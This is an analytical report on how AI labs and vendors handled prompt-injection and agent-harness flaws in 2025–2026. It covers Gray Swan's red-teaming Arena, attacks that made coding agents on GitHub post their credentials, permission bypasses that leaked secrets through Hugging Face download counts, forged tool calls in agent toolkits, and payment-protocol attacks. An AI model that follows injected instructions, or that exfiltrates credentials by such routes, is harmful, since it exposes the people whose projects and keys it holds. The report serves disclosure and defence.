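Even for closed models, "safe" was based on a light check, because Gray Swan generally tested each attack only once per model. An attack that works one time in five would pass that check four times out of five.

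A better argument for publishing is that the 95 attacks gave criminals little they couldn't easily find themselves. Qwen3 VL 235B was the easiest model to attack in the rerun, where 53% of the whole sample worked on it. Publishing also gave people who run the model real attacks for testing their filters. The argument seems sound for models that are already weak, but it would fail for a robust open-weight model.

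It is less clear what the developers of the open-weight models received. Dziemian says that Gray Swan shared data with "participating frontier labs" and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the collaborators. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not count as participating labs, then attacks on their models were shared with their American competitors but not with them.

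### Laboratories that sponsor a test of their own models

Anthropic proposed the 2026 Arena and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model had the best result. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the research paper. A laboratory that helps shape a test could favour scenarios that resemble its own models' training, even unintentionally. Attacks on coding agents succeeded least often, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Gray Swan suggests this is because the coding scenarios came from real transcripts and so looked more like the models' safety training.

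Several features of the competition limit this bias. Participants could not see which model they were attacking, so they could not hold back against a sponsor's model. A program checked whether the harmful action had happened. The institutes can rerun the complete test, and anyone can inspect the scenarios and the scoring. Meta helped with the design, but its SecAlign 70B was still among the more vulnerable models.

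The institutes are not complete outsiders either. CAISI contributed to the analysis method, and both institutes commented on the scoring and the scenarios. In the 2025 challenge, UK AISI supplied judges and put up prize money alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes the judges from the UK and US institutes as impartial, but according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the US institute's role as co-judge was announced only on 2 April, four days before the competition ended.

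The broad ranking is probably reliable, because the gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is too large for a few favorable scenarios to explain. Smaller differences are less certain.

A publicly funded test with no laboratory sponsors would remove one source of doubt. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), the British government research agency ARIA sought a partner to build something of this kind. The planned arena would test how agents deal securely with one another. It would be permanent and open to anyone in the world, with a prize pool of several million pounds.

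### Why some attacks stay secret

If a laboratory trains a model on every attack in a test, a good score may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those texts. Attacks that the laboratory has never seen better show whether the model's resistance carries over to new ones. They also let later testers compare old and new models fairly.

A test can lose its usefulness even if its attacks stay secret. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, built from the 2025 challenge, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a Gray Swan benchmark, where a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than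 rivals*. Anthropic says that recent Claude models had nearly saturated ART by mid-2026, and that it stopped reporting ART scores because they no longer separated one model from the next.

When models saturate a test, they may have become more secure or may have adapted to a known style of attack. Determining which requires collecting new attacks, so Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter.

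At least one more round took place. The newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reported that a challenge for the first quarter of 2026 launched in February with another $40,000 in prizes. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Participants attacked agents in 28 new scenarios, and the resulting benchmark contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models.

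Anthropic published results from this benchmark in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies a model's release. Gray Swan's news page lists no results of its own from the new round. The public scores therefore come from a company that is comparing its products with its competitors':

| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
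|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 20.8% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. That difference would, if anything, have helped the competitors. Anthropic also warns against direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because participants had used that model to develop the attacks. A model used this way is at a disadvantage because the test contains attacks that people refined against it. Anyone publishing a comparison should say which models the attacks were developed against.

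### Whether the shared data improved defences

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models may not be due to the sharing of attacks. A laboratory can make progress in other ways, and Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to the Arena data. OpenAI had also taken part in the Arena, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as its predecessor, so receiving attacks evidently doesn't guarantee progress.

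A lab could settle this by training two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with the shared attacks and one without, and testing both on the held-out attacks. Neither Anthropic's prompt-injection results nor Gray Swan's announcement includes such a comparison.

Other tests in the same system card show how much a model's measured robustness can depend on the choice of test. On the new benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was the less robust model in Anthropic's own browser tests without safeguards, where attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against it and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Anyone who used the benchmark to choose between them for a browser agent would have picked the model that did worse in the browser tests.

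The product around the model can affect security more than the model itself. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming data and another that blocks dangerous tool calls, no browser attack succeeded against either model in 129 scenarios. The first Arena left out these kinds of protection, so its data can help a laboratory train models but is of little use for judging how well finished products resist attacks.

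Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines attacks automatically. In coding scenarios, Shade's success rate fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. This is only partly independent evidence that Opus 5 is more robust, because Gray Swan supplied both the benchmark and the tool. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reasonably concludes from the benchmark results that no general cure exists, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

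### The agreement among six companies

AI laboratories also share information about flaws directly with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The vulnerabilities can include jailbreaks and other hostile inputs.

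This arrangement could fill the gap in the Arena's rule for laboratories. A member that learns of an attack on its own model can warn the others, whose models may well share the weakness. The Forum has built legal and technical safeguards so that members can do this without exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law. Recipients may use what they learn only for the safety and security purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which include improving safeguards, testing models and generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps.

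It is unclear whether the agreement covers the attacks in the Arena. The term "adversarial inputs" seems to include prompt injection, but the Frontier Model Forum says that sharing is limited to major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. An injection that makes a coding agent install malicious software might qualify, but one that makes a shopping assistant post a false review probably would not.

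Outsiders can check far less about the Frontier Model Forum's data exchange than about the Arena. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their efforts to improve security. By May, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no numbers and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Gray Swan at least published its scenarios and success rates, and gave two public institutes enough data to repeat the work.

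The Forum argues that the exchange should stay informal because companies would share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. It plans a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models, and may build further channels for governments and others. The first step does not include small agent platforms, which depend on those models.

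## Coding agents on GitHub: paid reports, missing advisories and repeated fixes

Gray Swan shared its attacks mainly with companies that train models and with two government institutes. When a flaw is in a finished product, the people who run that product also need to know. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that had worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had paid for his reports, but none had published an advisory. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, found flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google published advisories about his findings, so their users could act before he described the attacks in public.

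### How a coding agent can leak credentials

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where developers store code and work on it together. On a public project, anyone can open an issue, which reports a problem or asks for a change, or a pull request, which proposes new code. GitHub's Actions service can start a program whenever someone opens either one. Some projects use it to start an agent that sorts the issue or reviews the code. The agent usually holds credentials, such as a key to access its model and a token that lets it write to the project.

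Guan placed an indirect prompt injection in an issue or a pull request. The agent followed it, collected the credentials and posted them on GitHub, where the attacker could pick them up. The attack needs no server outside GitHub, so Guan called it "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers.

Guan first found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks pull requests for security flaws. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he then found that the same kind of attack worked against Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The Anthropic and Google agents could start as soon as the attacker posted the text. Copilot started only when a maintainer assigned the issue to it, but the attacker could hide the instructions so that they didn't appear on the page the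 maintainer saw.

The attack did not threaten every project that used these agents, because GitHub by default withholds credentials from a workflow when the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Guan notes that some maintainers override this setting but does not estimate how many.

### How the three vendors responded

Guan described the vendors' replies and payments in a 15 April 2026 post that appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The exact dates in the table come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*. That article summarizes other people's material, but its months for Anthropic and GitHub match those in The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

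| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| First reply | Asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue that it could not reproduce |
| Severity | 9.3, later 9.4 ("critical") | Not stated | Not "a significant security risk" |
| Payment | $100, on 25 November | $1,337, on 20 January 2026 | $500, on 4 March |
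| Change | Blocked one command | Gave the model extra instructions | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Notice to users | New security advice in the documentation; no advisory or CVE identifier | No advisory or CVE identifier | No advisory or CVE identifier |

Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's post and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web called the amount undisclosed.

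Payment size was a poor guide to how dangerous a flaw was. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated critical, while GitHub paid $500 for one it considered minor.

Anthropic told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the command he had used to find the credentials. Guan objected that an attacker could get the same information with other commands, and that Anthropic should instead have allowed only the few tools a reviewing agent needs. He told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle, although he had not tried to fully bypass the new block.

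Evidence for his view soon came from a related product. Microsoft (2026) found that the Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general Anthropic agent, could expose credentials when it processed untrusted text from GitHub. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, Microsoft reported this on 29 April, two weeks after Guan's post. Anthropic fixed it six days later by stopping the agent's file-reading tool from opening certain system files. Before the fix, an agent blocked from running a command might therefore still have reached credentials by reading a file. Microsoft published its findings 31 days after the fix, close to the 30 days that Google Project Zero gives users to update.

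Google changed its agent's standing instructions, but the agent kept the same tools. Guan concluded that the threat was essentially unchanged, because a hijacked agent could still do everything it could before.

GitHub at first couldn't reproduce the attack, and Guan's post doesn't give the number of attempts. He got the report reopened by examining Copilot's code, which showed that his attack had bypassed a filter meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. Because GitHub had built that filter, it could hardly call the leak acceptable behaviour.

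GitHub then paid him but still described the leak as an architectural limitation it already knew about. Black & White Path lists a fix on the day of the payment, but GitHub's reply, which Guan quotes, mentions only work on further restrictions. Copilot users therefore had no good reason to assume the problem was fixed.

Guan published everything 180 days after his first report and 66 days after his last. Under Project Zero's rule, he could have published the Anthropic attack on 25 December, 30 days after the fix. That would have shown attackers a method that also worked on Google's agent, while his report to Google was still open and before he had reported the Copilot flaw. He doesn't explain the wait in his post, but it protected users of the other products while leaving Anthropic's users uninformed for longer. Anthropic could have avoided this conflict by publishing a short advisory in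 November without attack details.

### What users lost when no advisory appeared

Many maintainers keep an agent at one chosen version, a practice called pinning, because an attacker who takes over the agent's repository could otherwise send malicious code to every project that uses it. For example, The Hacker News (2026) reports that RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action that would have let an attacker change the action itself by opening a single issue.

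A pinned project doesn't receive malicious updates, but it also doesn't receive fixes until a maintainer chooses a newer version. To do that, the maintainer needs to know that the old version is dangerous. Users of Claude Code Security Review had no advisory in the 141 days between Anthropic's fix and Guan's post. The Next Web points out that vulnerability scanners therefore had no identifier to look for and security teams had no record to track.

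The lack of information mattered more than the delayed update, because Anthropic's update blocked only one command. A maintainer who knew about the attack could have protected the project without any update, by removing credentials the agent didn't need or preventing outsiders from starting it. These measures work against many versions of the attack. Anthropic added security advice to its documentation, but a maintainer who had set up the agent months earlier had little reason to read it again.

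Maintainers also had no reason to check whether someone had already attacked them. Guan notes that the stolen credentials could appear in workflow logs, which people rarely read, and advises Copilot users to look for hidden instructions in issues they assigned to it earlier. Updating the agent doesn't help if an attacker has copied an API key, because the key keeps working until someone revokes it.

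How much harm resulted is unknown. Guan reports no victims. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting such vulnerabilities but gives no example involving these three agents. Trackr.live's timeline of RyotaK's reports mentions an exploitation involving Cline, another coding agent, in mid-February 2026. This suggests that attackers were interested in flaws of this kind, but it isn't evidence that they used the ones Guan reported.

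In the replies Guan quotes, Anthropic and GitHub discuss the design of their products but do not explain why they published no advisories. The Next Web suggests that no established framework exists for flaws that arise from a model's behaviour and have only partial fixes.

That can't be the whole reason, since Google published an ordinary advisory about Gemini CLI nine days after Guan's post, and Anthropic published one about Claude Code in June. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit both flaws, but in each case the finders had identified a specific mistake in the harness, and the vendor could name a version that corrected it. Anthropic and GitHub had treated Guan's attack as a consequence of how their products were meant to work. Users needed a warning in either case, because a thief can do the same damage with a credential however the vendor classifies the leak.

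### How each patch showed where to look next

Meged builds AI agents that test companies' security by attacking their systems with permission. He used similar techniques on the coding agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) dates Meged's first public account to late July 2026. He demonstrated the full attacks in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

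Elad Meged tested the agents in the vendors' own repositories, with their default settings. According to an attendee's notes on his talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, he chose the companies that build agents so that nobody could blame the results on a customer who didn't understand the technology.

In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged said that prompt injection was only the way in. The flaws were in the harness, which classified something as safe at one step and relied on that classification later, when circumstances had changed. For example, a harness may approve a command because it only reads data, and later post the agent's output as a public comment. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can publish any secret the command has read.

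Meged reported several such flaws in Anthropic's pipeline. Each time, Anthropic closed the route he had used. He then learned from the patch which actions Anthropic now considered safe and looked for a way to misuse one of them. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything to the repository or leaving a trace in the logs.

One publicly recorded flaw fits this description, although Help Net Security doesn't connect the two by CVE number. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-54316, concerns Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anyone can create pages there, and Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance, so Claude Code could fetch any page on it without asking the user. The site also counts downloads, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it encode secrets in a pattern of downloads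 and then read the counts.

Attackers also study patches for ordinary software, but those patches reveal holes in the old version, so users who update are safe. Each of Anthropic's patches pointed Meged towards a likely hole in the new version, and updating quickly can't fully protect users from that. A vendor can reduce the risk by searching for related flaws before it releases a patch, and by asking the finder to attack the proposed fix while the report is still private.

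Other people found the same pattern in Anthropic's products. RyotaK reported his main bypass in January, and Anthropic fixed it within four days, according to The Hacker News, but more hardening followed through the spring. By June, he said he had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. That number suggests that fixing each report quickly was not enough to eliminate the bypasses, but it doesn't measure the danger, because the reports could include many small variations.

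### Why paying per bypass can give the wrong signal

Anthropic paid Meged in every round. He thinks this was right and says the company treated him well, but he objects to what the payments imply. A bounty pays for one specific bug, so a vendor can close the report and treat the next one as a separate matter. He argued to Help Net Security that when the same person keeps getting through the same part of the system, closing the reports suggests that the vendor considers the problem solved while the underlying weakness remains.

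Meged also stressed that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". Each one closed the hole he had reported, and the pipeline already ran dozens of checks. But a patch can work as intended while the harness still relies on earlier judgements elsewhere.

The fixes may even have made users considerably safer. Meged said his attacks became harder to detect in each round, but we don't know from the interview whether they also took him longer to find. If the first took an afternoon and the last took a month, Anthropic's patches were making new attacks take longer to find, and few criminals might match his effort. If they all took an afternoon, the patches were achieving little. The number of bounties would be the same either way, so a vendor could learn more by asking each finder to record the time spent.

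Payment per bypass also affects what finders report. Someone who sees one cause behind five bypasses may earn more by submitting five reports than by explaining the cause once. A vendor could counter this by paying separately for an analysis that connects several bypasses, and by keeping the record of their shared cause open after closing the individual reports. Novee sells automated security testing and so benefits if customers believe that individual fixes are not enough, but RyotaK's long series of reports independently supports Meged's argument.

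According to Meged, a structural fix checks something again at the point where the harness uses it. The harness would check whether the output of an approved command is safe to make public before publishing it. This is harder than blocking a command, because the check has to recognise a secret in any form. GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials ran before Copilot published its work, but it missed the credentials when Guan's attack changed how they were written.

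The usual categories of weakness don't show the common cause either. In Meged's view, both flaws come from the same kind of mistake about trust. Anthropic's flaw has CWE labels for an overly permissive list and a hidden storage channel, while Google's advisory has labels for poor input checking and two kinds of command injection. The only label they share is exposure of sensitive information, which describes the result of the flaws rather than their cause.

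### Google's change to what its agent trusts

Meged contrasted the closed bounty reports with Google's approach. He said Google had presented the problem as structural by calling its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model". OSV's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), doesn't contain that phrase, but in it Google explains that it changed what Gemini CLI trusts. Google published the advisory on 24 April 2026 and rated the flaws 10.0, the maximum severity.

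Google made two changes to Gemini CLI. The first requires the working folder to be explicitly trusted before the agent loads configuration files from it. Previously, Gemini CLI trusted that folder automatically when it ran unattended. In a workflow that reviews strangers' pull requests, the folder can contain a stranger's configuration files, which could make the software run the stranger's code. The second change fixed a mode that approves tool calls automatically. In that mode, the agent had not enforced the user's list of permitted commands, so an attacker who hijacked it could run commands that weren't on the list.

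In the advisory, Google warns that these changes may stop existing workflows from loading their settings, and that some workflows may fail silently until their owners adjust the list of permitted commands. Google tells users to review every affected workflow. Those who process only trusted material can declare the folder trusted. Google tells others to follow its guidance on hardening the workflow before doing the same.

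Google has made real progress by removing a dangerous default, but the new version's safety still depends on what the user chooses. A hurried maintainer whose workflow has stopped working can restore it by declaring the folder trusted and skipping the rest. The software will then load a stranger's configuration files much as it did before, and a scanner that checks only the version number won't detect the problem.

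The new rule also leaves open how long trust should last. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports the security company sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. Mindgard had found that after a user approves a folder, the agents keep trusting it even after someone else changes its files. All three companies decided this was not a bug, and Google called it intended behaviour. Google's April advisory requires approval in more situations but doesn't mention renewing it.

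OpenAI's agent Codex had a related flaw. It runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area that protects a list of important files. When several stages of a workflow share one workspace, an early stage can leave something that isn't on that list, and a later stage treats it as trustworthy. Help Net Security gives the number of Google's advisory but no advisory or identifier for Codex.

### What the identifiers set in motion

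GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 17 June, in which Anthropic said that users on standard automatic updates had already received the fix and asked everyone else to update. Users who had pinned a version of Claude Code Security Review had received no such notice the previous November.

The CVE record followed on 23 June. Red Hat opened *Bug 2491853 (CVE-2026-54316)* (2026) within an hour. The tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, also quickly listed the flaw in its entry *Claude Code*. These entries alert people who maintain software for others, though they don't fix the flaw by themselves.

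Google's advisory had no CVE identifier for two months. The scanner company Snyk had listed the flaws by 27 April, in *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026), noting that no CVE was available. Other organisations seem to have depended on the identifier. CVE-2026-12537 appeared on 24 June, and the United Arab Emirates government issued an alert five days later, UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), which came 66 days after Google's advisory.

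The identifier also covers less than the advisory. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the flaw involving configuration files. It leaves out the flaw that caused the list of permitted commands to be ignored, which an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. The same update fixes both flaws, but someone who reads only the CVE record won't learn that the list of commands needs attention. The credits also differ, with Google's advisory thanking Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and the CVE record naming Meged and Devansh Batham.

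Severity scores helped users less than the descriptions did. The official record gives the Claude Code flaw 6.0 under CVSS version 4.0. Under version 3.1, GitLab lists 6.5, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists 9.1, which counts as critical. GitLab's score assumes that a user has to take part in the attack, but an agent on GitHub may run unattended. Without that assumption, the weight for user interaction rises from 0.62 to 0.85, and the score becomes 7.5. A score of 9.1 also requires some harm beyond data theft. A maintainer would do better to ask whether strangers can send text to the agent and which secrets it holds than to rely on the score.

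A high score doesn't mean that attacks are under way either. On 15 November, almost seven months after Google's advisory, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) still listed the Gemini flaw as not known to be exploited. It put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.2%.

### What to tell users when a fix is partial

Scanners stop warning about a flaw once a project installs the version that the advisory lists as fixed. This works when the update removes the flaw. If Anthropic had published a conventional advisory in November 2025 that listed its new version as fixed, it would have clearly helped users pinned to older versions by warning them of the danger. But users who updated would have seen the warning disappear while an attacker could still make the agent run other commands. The advisory would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved, as a series of bounties does in Meged's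 view.

An advisory for a partial fix should therefore describe the attack route that the update closes separately from the weakness that remains. Anthropic's most useful statement about its product was that the product was not hardened against prompt injection. Users needed this information as much as Guan did, because it meant they should not let strangers' text reach an agent that holds valuable credentials.

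Details of a bypass that still works would help attackers, so the vendor should keep them private while it prepares a fix. A general warning that a weakness remains gives away much less. Anyone can already read the patch to an open-source agent, and Meged found his next targets that way. Leaving the warning out mainly disadvantages users, who don't have time to study patches.

Keeping such a warning useful over time is harder. If a scanner flags every version of an agent forever, maintainers will silence it and may miss the next flaw they could fix. The vendor could publish a separate advisory for each route it closes, with its own identifier and fixed version, and link these advisories to one permanent page about the remaining weakness. When a new report shows that the weakness is more serious than the vendor thought, the vendor can update that page and notify users again. The page would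 also list earlier fixes, so readers could see, for example, that a new flaw was the fifth of its kind.

The advisory should also explain what to do besides updating. Google's does this well for workflow settings, but it doesn't tell users how to check for past attacks or when to replace their credentials. For Anthropic's change of November 2025, an advisory along these lines would have fitted on half a page. The wording and the test results are invented:

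> This version blocks a command that attackers could use to make the agent reveal credentials. It does not prevent prompt injection, and text in a pull request may still make the agent run other commands. Your project is exposed if people you don't trust can start the agent while it holds credentials. We recommend updating, limiting the agent to the tools it needs, and removing any credentials it can do without. If you can't update, the other two steps still reduce your risk. If outsiders could start the agent before you made these changes, we also recommend replacing its credentials and checking its logs and comments for signs of theft. We tested this version with 20 attacks written to get around the new block, making 25 attempts with each. Three of the attacks succeeded at least once. We are working on those and will update this notice.

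## One flaw, many recipients: CoreBreak, AIP-Bench and the ClawHub audit

An advisory reaches the users of one product, but a flaw can recur in several companies' products or in thousands of add-ons from different publishers. In 2026, finders handled this in different ways. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found that agent software from Amazon Web Services, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel lacked a similar check, and reported it to each company privately. Yedidel Louck of Ariel University in Israel gave the developers of three payment platforms 90 days before full details of 33 flaws would become public. Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 add-ons and publicly named eight malicious ones that people could still download.

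### Tool calls that no model had made

A harness is supposed to run a tool only after the model has produced a structured message naming the tool and its arguments. Ingber and Ivgi found harnesses that accepted any message in this form without checking that it came from the model. Attackers who could insert their own message where the harness would read it could choose the tool and its arguments, and in several cases the model never ran. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings, which the pair called CoreBreak, when they presented them at the Black Hat conference. A programme from the security company Straiker lists the talk on 5 August, a few hours before Meged's talk on coding agents.

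Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help against CoreBreak, because the attack bypasses the model. But flaws of this kind are easier to disclose, because a vendor can reproduce the attack in a few attempts and a check in the harness can block it completely.

The three vendors had made different mistakes:

| | AWS | Google | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AgentCore harness, a hosted service | Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | Two packages for running the coding agents Codex and OpenCode |
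| What the attacker needed | Permission to use the service | A way to add events to the agent's session history | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox |
| What the harness accepted | A tool call in the caller's own message | A forged approval for a sensitive tool | A request from a program that resembled an approved one |
| Repair | Rejects a tool call in the caller's final message | Checks each approval against the recorded call | Accepts a request once, if it matches a call the model made |
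| Date of repair | By 31 July | 16 July | 10 July |
| Severity (CVSS 4.0) | 8.6 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

The flaw in Google's ADK still affects users who have updated. ADK lets a developer require a person's approval before a sensitive tool runs, but older versions did not check that the approval matched the call the person had seen. As trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out, approval records from those versions can't prove by themselves that anyone approved what the agent did, which matters to companies that keep such records for their auditors.

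Google fixed a second flaw in the same release. In a newer, optional mode for resuming interrupted work, ADK could run a tool call that a user had written. Ingber and Ivgi said that Google assigned a CVE identifier only to the forged-approval flaw because it affected the default configuration. As with Gemini CLI, someone who reads only the CVE record learns of just one of the two flaws that the update fixed. The Hacker News found that one of Vercel's records names the wrong package and the other lists a fixed version that its own text contradicts.

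Users also got little help in finding out whether anyone had attacked them. The advisories and CVE records do not address whether attackers used the flaws before the repairs. Trackr.live suggests searching an agent's logs for tools that ran without a preceding model call. The search works only if the logs record both kinds of event under the expected names. Otherwise it may return nothing even if someone attacked the system.

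### Repairs on three different dates

Ingber and Ivgi sent the vendors working attack code and have not published it. They couldn't keep the idea behind the attack as private as the code, because each vendor released its fix when it was ready. ADK is open source, and Google described one change as stopping users from bypassing the model and running any registered tool. The fixed version came out on 16 July. AWS's service may have had a very similar flaw for another 15 days.

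A shared release date would have closed this gap, but Vercel's users would have waited three weeks longer for their fix. The staggered dates were probably the better choice, because an attacker needed permission to use the AWS service, and the vendors had made different mistakes, so Google's patch revealed more an idea for an attack than a ready-made one.

One vendor's fix can also help defenders elsewhere if they notice it. On 10 June, Vercel added protection against forged approvals, crediting Anthropic's security team and its model Claude. Google fixed its own forged-approval flaw 36 days later. Anyone who read Vercel's change could have asked whether other agent toolkits checked approvals properly, but a vendor that fixes its own product has no general duty to look for the same flaw in a competitor's product.

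### The shortcut that stayed in Strands

AWS fixed only its hosted service. According to Ingber and Ivgi, that service uses Strands, AWS's open-source toolkit, which developers can also run themselves. If the latest message in an agent's history contains a tool call, the Python version of Strands runs the tool without calling the model.

The developers added this shortcut deliberately, and the Strands Agents release notes list it as a new feature. Trackr.live describes it as a legitimate way to resume interrupted work, safe as long as the history contains only messages the software produced. It becomes dangerous when an application copies messages from outsiders into the history without removing tool calls.

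In April 2026, a contributor proposed removing the shortcut and warned that a tool call from outside could run without the model. The proposal closed on 19 June without being adopted, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code on 5 August. Because the project develops its code in public, an attacker could have read the warning at least three months before AWS finished repairing the hosted service, and no embargo with Ingber and Ivgi could make the warning secret again. AWS should also have checked its own service for the same problem after the warning. Even if it did, the service remained exposed for up to six weeks after the proposal closed.

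AWS told Ingber and Ivgi that the behaviour in Strands was the customer's responsibility, and it changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now states the danger plainly and tells developers to build an agent's history from their own application. It also provides code for developers who must accept outside messages, which removes tool calls from the end of the history. The code has to check again after each removal, because the new last message may also contain a tool call.

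The gap also affects some AWS hosting customers. AWS's *Security and access controls* states that agents on the company's general hosting service, without the managed harness, get "no server-side protection" against such calls. The developer has to reject them.

AWS has a reasonable case. Many applications are safe because they pass only plain text to Strands, and a CVE identifier for every version of the toolkit would trigger security warnings for all of them. But AWS, which maintains the toolkit, made the mistake of letting callers supply tool calls in its own hosted service, so other developers will probably make it too. A safer default would let Strands resume only from tool calls it had stored itself. The Hacker News notes that the code already contains a narrower rule of this kind for interrupted work.

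Even without changing the code, AWS could have notified developers who had no reason to reread the documentation. The only notice was AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a bulletin about the hosted service published on 4 August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, relayed the bulletin the same day, including its statement that customers did not need to act. This was true for customers of the hosted service, but a Strands developer who saw it might have stopped reading there.

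AWS issues notices for open-source agent code when it accepts that the code has a flaw. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) described a faulty check in a function in its AgentCore Python toolkit. Five weeks later, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) described another flaw of the same type in that function and named the affected versions. Strands users got no notice because AWS had classified the shortcut as intended behaviour.

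### A test set for agents that make payments

AIP-Bench tests software that lets agents find services and pay for them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) used it to document 11 flaws in the agent-coordination server CoralOS, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents toolkit, and 14 in Google's sample code for its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

Louck calls an attack structural if it can succeed with certainty no matter which model the agent uses. For example, CoralOS gets payment details from another server without verifying them, so a malicious server can supply the attacker's account. An attack is semantic if its success depends on the model, as with prompt injection.

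The tests use simple rules to determine success, such as whether the attacker's account appears in the payment request. Louck contrasts this with earlier benchmarks that use language models as judges, and wrongly cites AgentDojo as one of them. AgentDojo also checks results with ordinary programs.

As with CoreBreak, one successful run is enough to document a structural flaw, provided the record includes the software version and configuration. Louck recorded the exact version of the CoralOS code and a digital fingerprint of each result file, so others can check that nobody has altered the results.

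However, the reported success rate of 100% needs some qualification. Louck ran 11 of the 33 attacks against working software and established the rest mainly by analysing code. One of the 33 combines three others. Nine of the flaws are timing errors. For instance, two requests can spend the same payment token if both pass a check before either is recorded. In Louck's timing experiment, this worked in 30% to 57% of trials with ordinary timing and in every trial when the requests were synchronised.

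Some attacks also require the attacker to already have significant control, such as over the registry that tells agents where to find one another. The 100% figure describes what happens once an attacker has that control and doesn't measure how many attackers could gain it. None of the experiments moved real money.

### An embargo with a fixed end

Louck notified all three developers on 6 July 2026 and told them the embargo would end on 4 October. The preprint of 27 July described the flaws but left out the attack code and their exact locations in the software. Gray Swan, by contrast, had set no date for publishing the rest of its Arena attacks.

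But the schedule included no extra time for users to install a patch. A patch released on day 89 would have given them one day before the details were published, compared with 30 days under Google Project Zero's policy.

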